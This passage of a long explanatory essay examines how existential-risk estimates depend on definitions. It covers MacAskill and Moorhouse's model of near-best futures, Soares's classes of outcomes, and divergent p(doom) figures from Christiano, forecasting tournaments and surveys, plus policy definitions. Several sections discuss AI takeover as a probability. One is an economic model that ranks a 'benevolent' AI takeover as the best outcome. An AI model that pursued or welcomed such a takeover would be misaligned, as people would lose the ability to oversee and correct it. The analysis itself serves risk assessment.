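
about a fifth of what they might have assumed.

That example has a small inconsistency. In the model, F is the value of the future *if humanity survives*, and well-run worlds survive more often, so F should be about 0.12. This correction strengthens MacAskill's point, because removing all the risk would then gain only 0.0038, while making every surviving future ideal would gain about 0.70, or 185 times as much.

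The formula assumes that F is positive. If F were −0.1, increasing the chance of survival would make the expected future worse. MacAskill accepts that F could be negative in the worlds people save, even if the future is good on average, because a world close to catastrophe may also be more likely to produce terrible suffering. Moorhouse said in the forum thread that the series mostly leaves out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill do not consider them very unlikely.

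### Why might near-best futures be rare?

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" to explain why F might realistically be as low as 0.1 in a future without catastrophe. At any time, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond it. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

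They argue that even this world could contain a serious moral mistake that its inhabitants don't notice. Its population might be far too small if extra happy lives have value. Its people might own digital minds that deserve freedom. If they instead gave those minds votes, the minds could outvote humanity, which would be disastrous if human values are especially important. People might spend their lives on friendship and achievement when only pleasure matters, or become blissful "happiness machines" when other things matter too. Often no choice would be safe on every reasonable moral view.

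People's views of the present give some support to the idea that humanity can survive and still be doomed. Many religious believers think most people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. People who care equally about everyone in the world see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. These groups disagree about what is wrong, but each could say that society has lost a large part of its potential value.

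MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

They also consider a model in which a future's value is the product of five factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The expected product is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. They put the best feasible future at 0.48, which is the 99.9th percentile, but elsewhere they define it as the 99.99th percentile, which would be about 0.64. A future would then need to score at least 0.32 to be worth half as much as the best feasible one, and only about 0.6 percent of random futures would.

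Near-best futures are so rare in this model because it multiplies the factors. If it averaged them instead, a terrible score on one of six factors could lower a future's value by at most a sixth of the maximum. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a person with good health, work and relationships may still have a far from excellent life because of severe depression. That is a good reason to think some flaws spoil other goods, but it doesn't show that every important flaw does. The model also can't represent a future worse than extinction, because multiplying values between 0 and 1 never gives a negative number.

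### Which values are easy to satisfy?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures come close to the best, and "fussy" if very few do. As a rough test, a view is fussy if humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of achieving at least half the possible value. The test assumes that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to achieve the best outcome. They discuss separately whether future people might try harder.

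An *unbounded* view sets no limit on how good the universe could be. They think the most plausible version is roughly linear, so twice the resources, used equally well, create twice the value. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best future.

Even a huge civilization of free and happy people could waste most of its potential if the best use of resources is much better than nearly all others. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But *Against Maxipok* also notes that in many psychological experiments, perceived intensity grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that the best experiences might not be so extreme. Neither finding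 is a reliable guide to what minds very different from ours could experience.

On a *bounded* view, value has an upper limit, so one might expect a good future to get close to it easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this depends on what the limit applies to:

- If it applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably a tiny part of the total. A short enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so within humanity's reach the view works like a linear one.
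- If it applies only to the difference humanity makes, and one measures goods and bads separately, a little suffering can ruin an enormous future. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star already achieves half of the maximum, and bads count as much as goods. A civilization around 10^22 stars could then lose at least half of the maximum because of one star's worth of bads.
- If it applies to humanity's difference and one subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, the view can be easygoing. But a million galaxies of misery, offset by just enough happiness elsewhere, would become a mostly great future after someone added a single common-sense utopia.

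MacAskill and Moorhouse find the last result strange and conclude that most plausible views are fussy. But fussy views have strange results too. On a linear view, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. *Beyond Existential Risk* grants that common sense wouldn't give up that utopia for even a 0.1 percent chance of any better future, with extinction otherwise. They have shown that an easygoing attitude is hard to turn into a tidy theory, but not that the attitude is wrong. They also consider only views that can compare every pair of futures.

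### Objections from the forum

One participant in the 2026 thread accepted that near-best futures are rare but disliked the series' comparison of reaching one to sailing to a small island. The participant preferred to think of society as a ship moving through better and worse parts of the sea. If we will probably miss the island, we might do better to improve the ship and aim for a good part of the sea that is easy to reach.

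Moorhouse partly agreed. A plan that maximized the chance of a great future might do harm in every other case, for example by giving all power to one group and hoping it used that power well. He replied that aiming for great futures is only a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, and that even the plan with the highest expected value need not be the right one. He hopes that aiming high and improving things gradually will usually lead to similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

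Another objection, from a reader of *Against Maxipok*, is about where to draw the line between surviving badly and not surviving. The reader suspects that most lock-ins that move humanity away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had, and would count them as existential catastrophes. MacAskill's cutoff is 0.1 percent. If humanity could have reached the best future but was locked into one worth 5 percent as much, the reader would call that an existential catastrophe and MacAskill would call it survival, even if they agreed about how good that future was.

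### Grading futures from utopia to dystopia

Several categories might describe surviving futures better than a single cutoff. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), Nate Soares sorts outcomes into seven classes. Rob Bensinger expanded the essay from a shorter draft and devised many of its distinctions.

| Class | How good the future is |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | at least 95% of its potential value |
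| Weak utopia | less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilizations |
| Pretty good | worse than weak utopia, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | worse than pretty good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | in the same range, with little or no conscious experience |
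| Weak dystopia | worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | about as bad as physically possible |

Unlike the product of factors, the list can represent futures worse than extinction. But some of its classes are extremely wide. A weak dystopia could be slightly worse than nothing or contain more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Soares gives a strong dystopia less than a 0.5 percent chance in each scenario he considers, but this doesn't imply that s-risks are equally unlikely, since most of them would fall short of the worst physically possible future.

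The classes also don't specify who is in control. Comfortable disempowerment could be a utopia if the AIs used the universe well, or "unconscious meh" if they filled it with paperclips and kept a few billion happy humans on one planet. A common-sense utopia that never left the solar system might also belong in "unconscious meh", because almost all of the reachable universe would be empty. It would be wonderful to live in, but someone who adds up value across space would consider it far worse than a universe full of fairly happy people.

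One commenter was unsure whose values to use when sorting futures into the classes, and complained that the exercise mixed a question about ethics with one about what will happen. Another replied that readers should use their own idea of what is good. People using the list therefore share names for the classes, but could put the same future in different classes.

Soares's estimates show how demanding such a scale can be. If humans never build superintelligence but keep control of the reachable universe, his odds are about 14 percent for strong utopia and 68 percent for weak utopia. He still calls giving up superintelligence "a huge tragedy, relative to how good the future could go".

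### Better than today and far below the best

A common-sense utopia is the hardest future to call "doomed", because its people are free, safe and happier than we are. *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* argues that a future based on "normal human values" adds hardly anything to expected value compared with utopia. A commenter replied that a superintelligence with normal human values "seems like a big win to me!" The two may agree about what life in that future would be like and differ only on how much it is worth.

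Suppose the common-sense utopia is worth 0.05 on MacAskill's scale and nothing better can ever replace it. Compared with the best feasible future, it loses 95 percent of the value. But Greaves measures an existential catastrophe against what people could expect beforehand, which in MacAskill's example is 0.08. The loss is then

1 − 0.05/0.08 = 0.375,

or about 38 percent, too little to count with α at one half. Someone can therefore believe that humanity will miss nearly all of its potential without believing that anything catastrophic will happen to it.

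On a linear view, by contrast, a common-sense utopia around one star out of 10^22 has a value so close to zero that, by MacAskill's definition, humanity has not survived. Even an ideal civilization filling the Milky Way would not count as survival. It is strange to say this of trillions of flourishing people, and it shows how far the technical meaning of "surviving" can be from the ordinary one.

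Moorhouse warned in the thread that measuring futures as fractions of the best one can create a "missing mood". A future worth one ten-thousandth of the best sounds barren, but its joy, freedom and discoveries would be real, and could exceed all the good in human history so far. The people living in it might not know that anything was missing.

Ines can test whether she considers such a future doom by comparing it with a gamble. As MacAskill and Moorhouse define value, a future that has lost 90 percent of the achievable value is as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. If Ines says that a common-sense utopia has lost more than 90 percent, she should hope for the gamble. She could still refuse to take it, since it may be wrong to risk other people's lives for a better outcome. But if she would be relieved to learn that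 humanity was getting the common-sense utopia instead, she values it more highly than her verdict implies.

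## What does a stated probability of doom measure?

"P(doom)" is a person's stated probability that the future will go catastrophically wrong, usually because of AI. The term began partly as a joke, but researchers and company leaders now quote their numbers seriously. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list estimates from 0 percent, for the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They warn that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that many of the people listed gave no time frame. Some of the spread must therefore come from people estimating different things.

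### One forecaster, several numbers

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published guesses about how badly AI might turn out. He may have changed his mind since, but the guesses are still useful because he gave separate probabilities for outcomes that most people combine. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labor obsolete.

- **AI takeover: 22 percent.** AI systems that don't share our values, or care much about helping us, end up governing the world. Systems built by humans account for 15 points, and systems that AIs build later account for 7.
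- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20 percent.** Takeover causes 11 points of this. Other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, make up the other 9.
- **Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46 percent.** This combines the 22 points for takeover, the 9 points for mass death without takeover, and 15 points for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

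Adding the three headline figures would give 88 percent, because it would count some futures two or three times. Dividing the possibilities into outcomes that exclude one another shows how the figures overlap:

| Outcome | Probability | AI takeover | Most humans die | Future damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive the ten years | 11% | yes | no | yes |
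| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| Humanity ruins its future some other way | 15% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |
| Total for "yes" | | 22% | 20% | 46% |

If someone had asked Christiano for his p(doom), he could truthfully have said 11 percent, his probability that AIs take over and most people die. He could also have said 20, 22 or 46 percent. The highest answer is about four times the lowest, although his view of the future is the same in each case.

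None of these figures is a probability of extinction. Christiano explained that by "most" he meant more than half, so the event would count if 5 billion people died and about 3 billion survived. His figures imply only that extinction within ten years of powerful AI has a probability of at most 20 percent. One reader guessed that Christiano would expect fewer than 70 percent of the futures with mass death to end in extinction, which would lower that limit to 14 percent. Christiano admitted that he had been imprecise in adding up the 46 percent, because he had treated "most humans die without a takeover" as roughly the same as extinction. If humanity could recover from some of those disasters, the total should be a little lower.

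It also matters whether a forecast allows for people trying to prevent the outcome. Christiano's 15 percent for takeover by human-built systems did allow for this. He would have said 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid takeover. Another participant in the discussion gave a figure above 95 percent, but this was the chance of disaster if the measures people tried proved inadequate, and it is hard to see how that could be low. Comparing it directly with Christiano's 22 percent would greatly exaggerate their disagreement, though they did disagree about how hard the problem was.

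Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next. The difference between his 20 and 22 percent estimates therefore means very little, but the difference between 11 and 46 percent is more informative because the larger estimate includes categories of disaster that the smaller one leaves out.

Others often drop these distinctions when they repeat the numbers. Grey and Segerie list Christiano at 46 percent. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) put him at about 50 percent, after noting in a footnote that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction this century. A reader who relied on that footnote would think Christiano's probability of extinction was more than twice the maximum his ten-year figures allow. Growiec and Prettner also make the common mistake of reporting Toby Ord's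 1 in 6 as a probability of extinction.

Grey and Segerie's list gives the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50 percent. The two lists don't show whether he changed his mind or was answering a different question.

### Forecasts that fix their terms

Asking the same people about two carefully defined outcomes can show how much definitions matter. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the chances of various disasters. They included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, so even the Black Death might not qualify, because it took decades. Extinction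 meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

The median forecasts for AI by 2100 were:

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |

Each group's estimate for catastrophe is four to six times its estimate for extinction. The experts' estimates exceed the superforecasters' by a similar amount, a factor of 5.6 for catastrophe and about 8 for extinction. A reader who overlooked the difference in definitions could compare the superforecasters' 2.13 percent for catastrophe with the experts' 3 percent for extinction and conclude that the two groups nearly agree.

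The forecasts for all causes combined show the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The institute, which ran the tournament, found that people more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.

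*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side, even though the organizers offered prizes for persuasive arguments. The organizers had also fixed the terms, so different definitions can't explain why the disagreement persisted. Part of the explanation may be who took part, since 42 percent of the experts but only 9 percent of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously. The forecasts are also old, having closed a month before ChatGPT came out. The superforecasters had already underestimated how soon anyone would spend heavily on training a single AI model.

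*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 follow-up project that looked for the source of the disagreement. The project brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which either the population stayed below 1 million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. By the end, the concerned group put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent, a ratio of more than 160.

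Rosenberg and colleagues then asked the groups about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median estimates were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. Most of the disagreement had gone, although neither group had changed its mind. Because the new question both extended the deadline and widened the range of harms, we can't tell which change mattered more. But the groups clearly disagreed about timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics expected this in 2450.

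The project's strict definition also excludes outcomes that other people would call doom, such as a stable tyranny or a rich and populous world under permanent AI rule. One commenter, who was about as worried as the concerned group, thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction and found the focus on extinction misleading.

### How wording moves the answer

Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They gave different respondents one of three similar questions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The differences were in the cause and the deadline:

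| Cause and deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The median probability respondents gave for disaster from losing control of AI was twice the median for disaster from AI advances in general. These answers don't fit together, because the general question already includes disasters caused by losing control. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability above 10 percent.

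The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. A writer can therefore quote 16.2 percent to alarm readers or 5 percent to reassure them, using the same replies. The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, but Grey and Segerie call the 14.4 percent an "extinction risk".

The format of the answer can matter more than the wording. In a public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different examples of unlikely events, which may have caused some of the difference. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems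 likely, but a smaller effect could still be large relative to an estimate below 1 percent.

### What the newest estimates count

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the same experts estimated the chances of harms of very different sizes. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median for an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of humanity by the same date was 1 percent if AI progress was slow and 5 percent if it was rapid. Superforecasters had been less worried than the experts in 2022, but they gave the smaller event a higher probability, 70 percent.

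MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of such outcomes within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a catastrophe is much higher, at about 800 million deaths. The experts in the two studies are mostly describing different events, so their estimates can differ without contradicting one another.

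Several other recent estimates come closer to what people usually mean by p(doom):

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5%, of which AI contributes about 3 points |
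| 59 people at a meeting of existential risk researchers and leaders, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | about 50% (median) |
| Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | about 35% |

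The Harvard result shows that differences in definition do not explain every difference between estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) adapted its question from one that had drawn a median answer of 5 percent from AI researchers. The Harvard audience's median was ten times as high. The organizers had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had improved a great deal between the two surveys. But people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are likely to be more worried about it than most.

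The 59 people at the February meeting answered the same question but disagreed about what it meant. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another put the probability of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but did not think disempowerment had to make the future bad. A third asked how much control most of us have over our lives today. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, partly because people disagreed about whether those without power are doomed.

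Even when two people share a definition, one may report a private impression and the other a number adjusted for what everyone else thinks. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. After reading the tournament's results, he lowered it to between 20 and 25 percent and said his intuition would go no further. The original figure is better evidence of how he read the arguments, while the lower one is a better guide to what he would bet. Averaging several adjusted numbers counts some people's opinions more than once.

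Real disagreements about AI remain. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry seek out the arguments, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

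### Equal totals, different futures

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, break p(doom) into four probabilities. Each one assumes that the steps before it have happened:

- *p*₁: someone builds transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans.
- *p*₂: that AI takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃: its goals are misaligned with human flourishing.
- *p*₄: its goals start out well aligned, but it can't correct them when circumstances change.

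Doom follows if the AI takes over and its goals are either wrong from the start or go wrong later:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, this comes to 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent. Many other combinations give nearly the same total. Growiec and Prettner made up several to match the published estimates of well-known people, and they stress that those people never endorsed the components. The probabilities of the other outcomes in three of their examples are easy to work out:

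| Example | No transformative AI | AI without takeover | Benevolent AI takeover | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

The agnostic and the believer in loving machines have almost the same p(doom), but the agnostic thinks life may well go on much as before, while the believer is certain the economy will grow faster. Growiec and Prettner value these futures by how much people can consume. In their model, growth becomes explosive only after AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. They therefore rank a benevolent takeover, which they call "cornucopia", as the best outcome.

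Someone who values self-government might count any permanent AI takeover as doom. Their p(doom) is *p*₁*p*₂, which is 25 percent for the agnostic example, 30 percent for loving machines and 80 percent for Grok. Grok had the lowest p(doom) before and now has by far the highest. The forecasts are the same, but a benevolent takeover, previously the best possible outcome, now counts as doom.

Even among people who care only about consumption, the same p(doom) can be worth accepting or not. Growiec and Prettner measure the value of consuming *C* times the minimum needed to survive as

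u(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where a higher θ means more aversion to risk. With θ = 2, a person at ten times subsistence already has 0.9 of the maximum possible value of 1, so unlimited wealth could add only another 0.1. Risking extinction for it is a bad bargain. If θ is 1 or less, value has no upper limit, and enough growth can in principle make up for a substantial risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner think θ is above 1 for most people. They conclude that even a low p(doom) justifies spending much more on AI safety, and that if the risk can't be brought down to zero, it may be better not to build transformative AI at all.

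Futures with the same total can also differ in timing. The paper counts as doom both a world where AI kills everyone on the first day and one where it provides for them very well for a century before making a fatal mistake. Both add equally to p(doom), but anyone who gives less weight to later years will consider the second much less bad.

### Can one number be converted into another?

To turn a probability of takeover into a probability of extinction, one needs to know how likely extinction is with and without a takeover:

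P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction if takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(extinction if no takeover).

Shlegeris's estimate can be partly converted this way. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction. Shlegeris has said he mostly agrees. His 35 percent for takeover within ten years then implies about a 9 percent chance of extinction from such a takeover (0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875), though the extinction could come much later than the takeover. The total chance of extinction would also include extinction without a takeover.

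The calculation goes wrong if the missing figure comes from another person. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on a podcast that his p(doom) was about 12 percent and that his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9 percent. So he thinks at least three quarters of doomed futures end in extinction by 2050. Applying that share to Christiano's 46 percent would give about 35 percent for extinction, but Christiano's own figures imply at most 20 percent within ten years of powerful AI. The two men picture different kinds of doom, so each has to supply his own share.

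If a person gives only a combined probability, a reader can set limits on the chance of each outcome but can't calculate it exactly. A 25 percent chance of "extinction or permanent disempowerment" is compatible with any chance of extinction from 0 to 25 percent. Conversely, if the chance of extinction is 5 percent, the combined probability could be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent.

Converting an estimate to a different date also requires extra information. The experts in the 2026 survey gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Spreading this risk evenly over the years would imply about 3.4 percent by 2050, but their median for 2050 was 5 percent because they expected more of the danger to come early. Getting a figure that doesn't depend on the speed of progress would also require knowing how likely each expert thinks rapid progress is.

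### Is the single number worth keeping?

Critics of p(doom) can point out that it combines a forecast with a value judgment and hides both. It may also give a false impression of knowledge. One researcher who replied to Christiano gave a 31 percent chance to doom, 36 percent to things turning out fine, and 33 percent to outcomes that fit none of the usual categories. These numbers were close to Christiano's, but the researcher thought the similarity probably showed how uninformative such numbers are, rather than confirming them.

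Others object to asking the question at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of how the survey of AI researchers framed extinction, along with the wider complaint that speculation about the far future draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. Such speculation could have that effect whether or not the estimates are good.

Words can hide larger differences than numbers do. Some of the skeptics in the 2023 project described a 1 percent risk as high, and one called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". If both groups had said only that they were worried about AI, nobody would have known that their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. Numbers also provide a record of what people believed. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on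 what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people have been debating these dangers since the 1960s and will continue to, and that forecasts let us track how their beliefs change.

That is a good argument for keeping numbers, but not for keeping only one. Nobody can track beliefs over time without knowing which outcome they were about. Christiano needed just three figures to show that he thought takeover and mass death about equally likely, and a ruined future more than twice as likely as either. Tom, who cares only about survival, could take the 20 percent for mass death as an upper limit on what he feared in those ten years. Ines would want the 46 percent for a ruined future. None of the three figures would help Mara, who wants to know about the coasts.

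## Do finer distinctions lead to better decisions?

Separate estimates for extinction, mass death and lost coasts take more work than a single p(doom), and they are worth making only if somebody would act differently because of them. In a comment on Gary Marcus's essay *p(doom)*, Aryeh Englander, who was then writing a dissertation on estimating such risks, says he first asks which probabilities would change a decision. If a government would make the same sacrifices at any p(doom) between 10 and 90 percent, and all plausible estimates lie in that range, it doesn't need a more precise figure. The same test applies to distinctions between outcomes.

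### How a budget moves

Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend on one of three programs, and everyone agrees about what each would achieve. The figures are imaginary.

| Program | People who keep their coastal homes | Expected deaths prevented | Cut in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defense | 100,000 | 100 | none |
| Pandemic preparedness | none | 20,000 | 1 in 100 million |
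| Extinction prevention | none | 8,000 | 1 in 1 million |

A government that counts only the loss of coastal communities would spend the whole billion on sea walls. If it counts deaths, it would spend the money on pandemic preparedness. If it counts only extinction, extinction prevention is 100 times as good as the next best program.

Someone who cares about more than one of these has to compare them. Coastal defense beats pandemic preparedness if losing a home is more than about a fifth as bad as dying, because 19,900 extra deaths would then matter less than 100,000 lost homes. Extinction prevention beats pandemic preparedness if losing humanity's future, not counting the deaths of everyone alive, is worse than about 12 billion deaths. A totalist who expects 10^16 future lives should therefore choose extinction prevention, while someone who gives no weight to people who are never born should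 choose pandemic preparedness. Real governments can split their budgets, and usually should, since the first sea walls and vaccine factories do more good than later ones.

Critics of talk about AI and extinction fear that public concern may be limited like a budget, so that concern about one risk leaves less for others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about existential threats from AI, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, while a control group read none.

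The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which worried people more throughout. In one experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment did not reproduce this. These results are reassuring about people's concerns just after reading the news, but they don't show that legislators, who have limited time and money, can attend to both problems.

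### What the US government counts

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires a regular assessment of such risks. The Act's definitions are in *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, compares the Act's terms with others, including two from papers for the United Nations disaster agency.

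| Source | Term | Meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act | existential risk | potential for an outcome that results in human extinction | permanent tyranny, disempowerment, or collapse without recovery |
| The Act | global catastrophic risk | risk of events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" | any minimum number of deaths, and whether the setback is permanent |
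| The Act | global catastrophic and existential threats | threats that may destroy critical infrastructure, make it fail across a whole system, or significantly harm civilization | any requirement that the damage be global |
| UN paper | global catastrophic risk | more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage | lasting harm to government or quality of life; apparently, slow disasters |
| UN paper | existential risk | extinction or the "irreversible end of development" | perhaps a stable tyranny that keeps developing |

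The Act's combined term can apply to much less severe events than either of its two parts. Read literally, it could cover a cyberattack that wrecked one country's power grid, although nobody would expect humans to die out. An official could therefore call the attack an "existential threat" with some support from the Act, even though the Act's definition of existential risk would exclude it.

The U.S. Code also requires experts to estimate the risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Keeping the two apart helps readers see whether experts disagree about how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. But most of the sea-level rise in Mara's forecast would happen after those 30 years.

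Willis and colleagues show why it is awkward to define a global catastrophe by deaths alone. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so both seem to qualify by the UN paper's numbers. Presumably the definition is meant for new and sudden events, but then it misses gradual ones. An event that killed relatively few people could also stop civil society from functioning. The RAND team therefore assessed four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities, such as health and control over one's surroundings. They mention human disempowerment as a possible consequence of AI, even though it would not count as existential under the Act.

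They also judge that 2°C of warming is likely and would be catastrophic locally or regionally, but not globally. Mara could fully agree, but a list restricted to global catastrophes would leave out her town. As Willis and colleagues point out, the usual definitions are based on how widely a harm spreads, not on which communities suffer it.

Their most important caution is that they have low confidence in the understanding of how a catastrophe might lead to collapse or extinction, though they have high confidence that extinction would be permanent and medium confidence in what they know about recovery from catastrophes. Officials often can't know in advance which class a disaster belongs to, but some decisions don't depend on it. For example, a stockpile of food would be useful after a nuclear war that killed a billion people, and might prevent the same war from ending in extinction.

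### Changing the meaning in the middle of an argument

A broad class of outcomes is at least as likely as any narrower class within it, but the narrowest class is often the worst. A speaker who combines the probability of "doom" in a broad sense with the badness of "doom" in a narrow sense therefore overstates the danger.

For example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a global catastrophe this century, including a 1 percent chance of extinction. If a catastrophe with recovery destroys 5 percent of the future's value and extinction destroys all of it, the expected loss is

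(0.29 × 0.05) + (0.01 × 1) = 0.0245,

or about 2.5 percent. A speaker who announces a 30 percent chance of doom and then describes the death of the last human suggests a loss of 30 percent, twelve times too much.

A small real example comes from *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, in which the Federation of American Scientists supported an earlier Senate bill on these risks. The federation complained that several "global catastrophic risks" had caught the government unprepared, and in the next sentence called them "these existential threats", with pandemics and climate change as examples. Covid, the most recent pandemic, killed about one person in a thousand by Marcus's figure. A future pandemic might be far worse, but one that severe is less likely than a pandemic of any kind.

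Skeptics can make the opposite mistake of concluding that there is nothing to fear because extinction is unlikely. Marcus avoids this mistake. He struggles to think of a realistic way for AI to kill everyone, but thinks an incident that kills at least 1 percent of humanity (about 80 million people) is much more likely. In one of his scenarios, people betting on a fall in the stock market use AI to shut down the US power grid, the US wrongly blames Russia, and a war follows.

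Even Marcus's term changes meaning. Later in the essay, he imagines a world where rich children have human tutors and poor ones get unreliable AI, then writes that "you can have catastrophe without mass death". That world would be unjust, but it does not fit his earlier definition of catastrophe.

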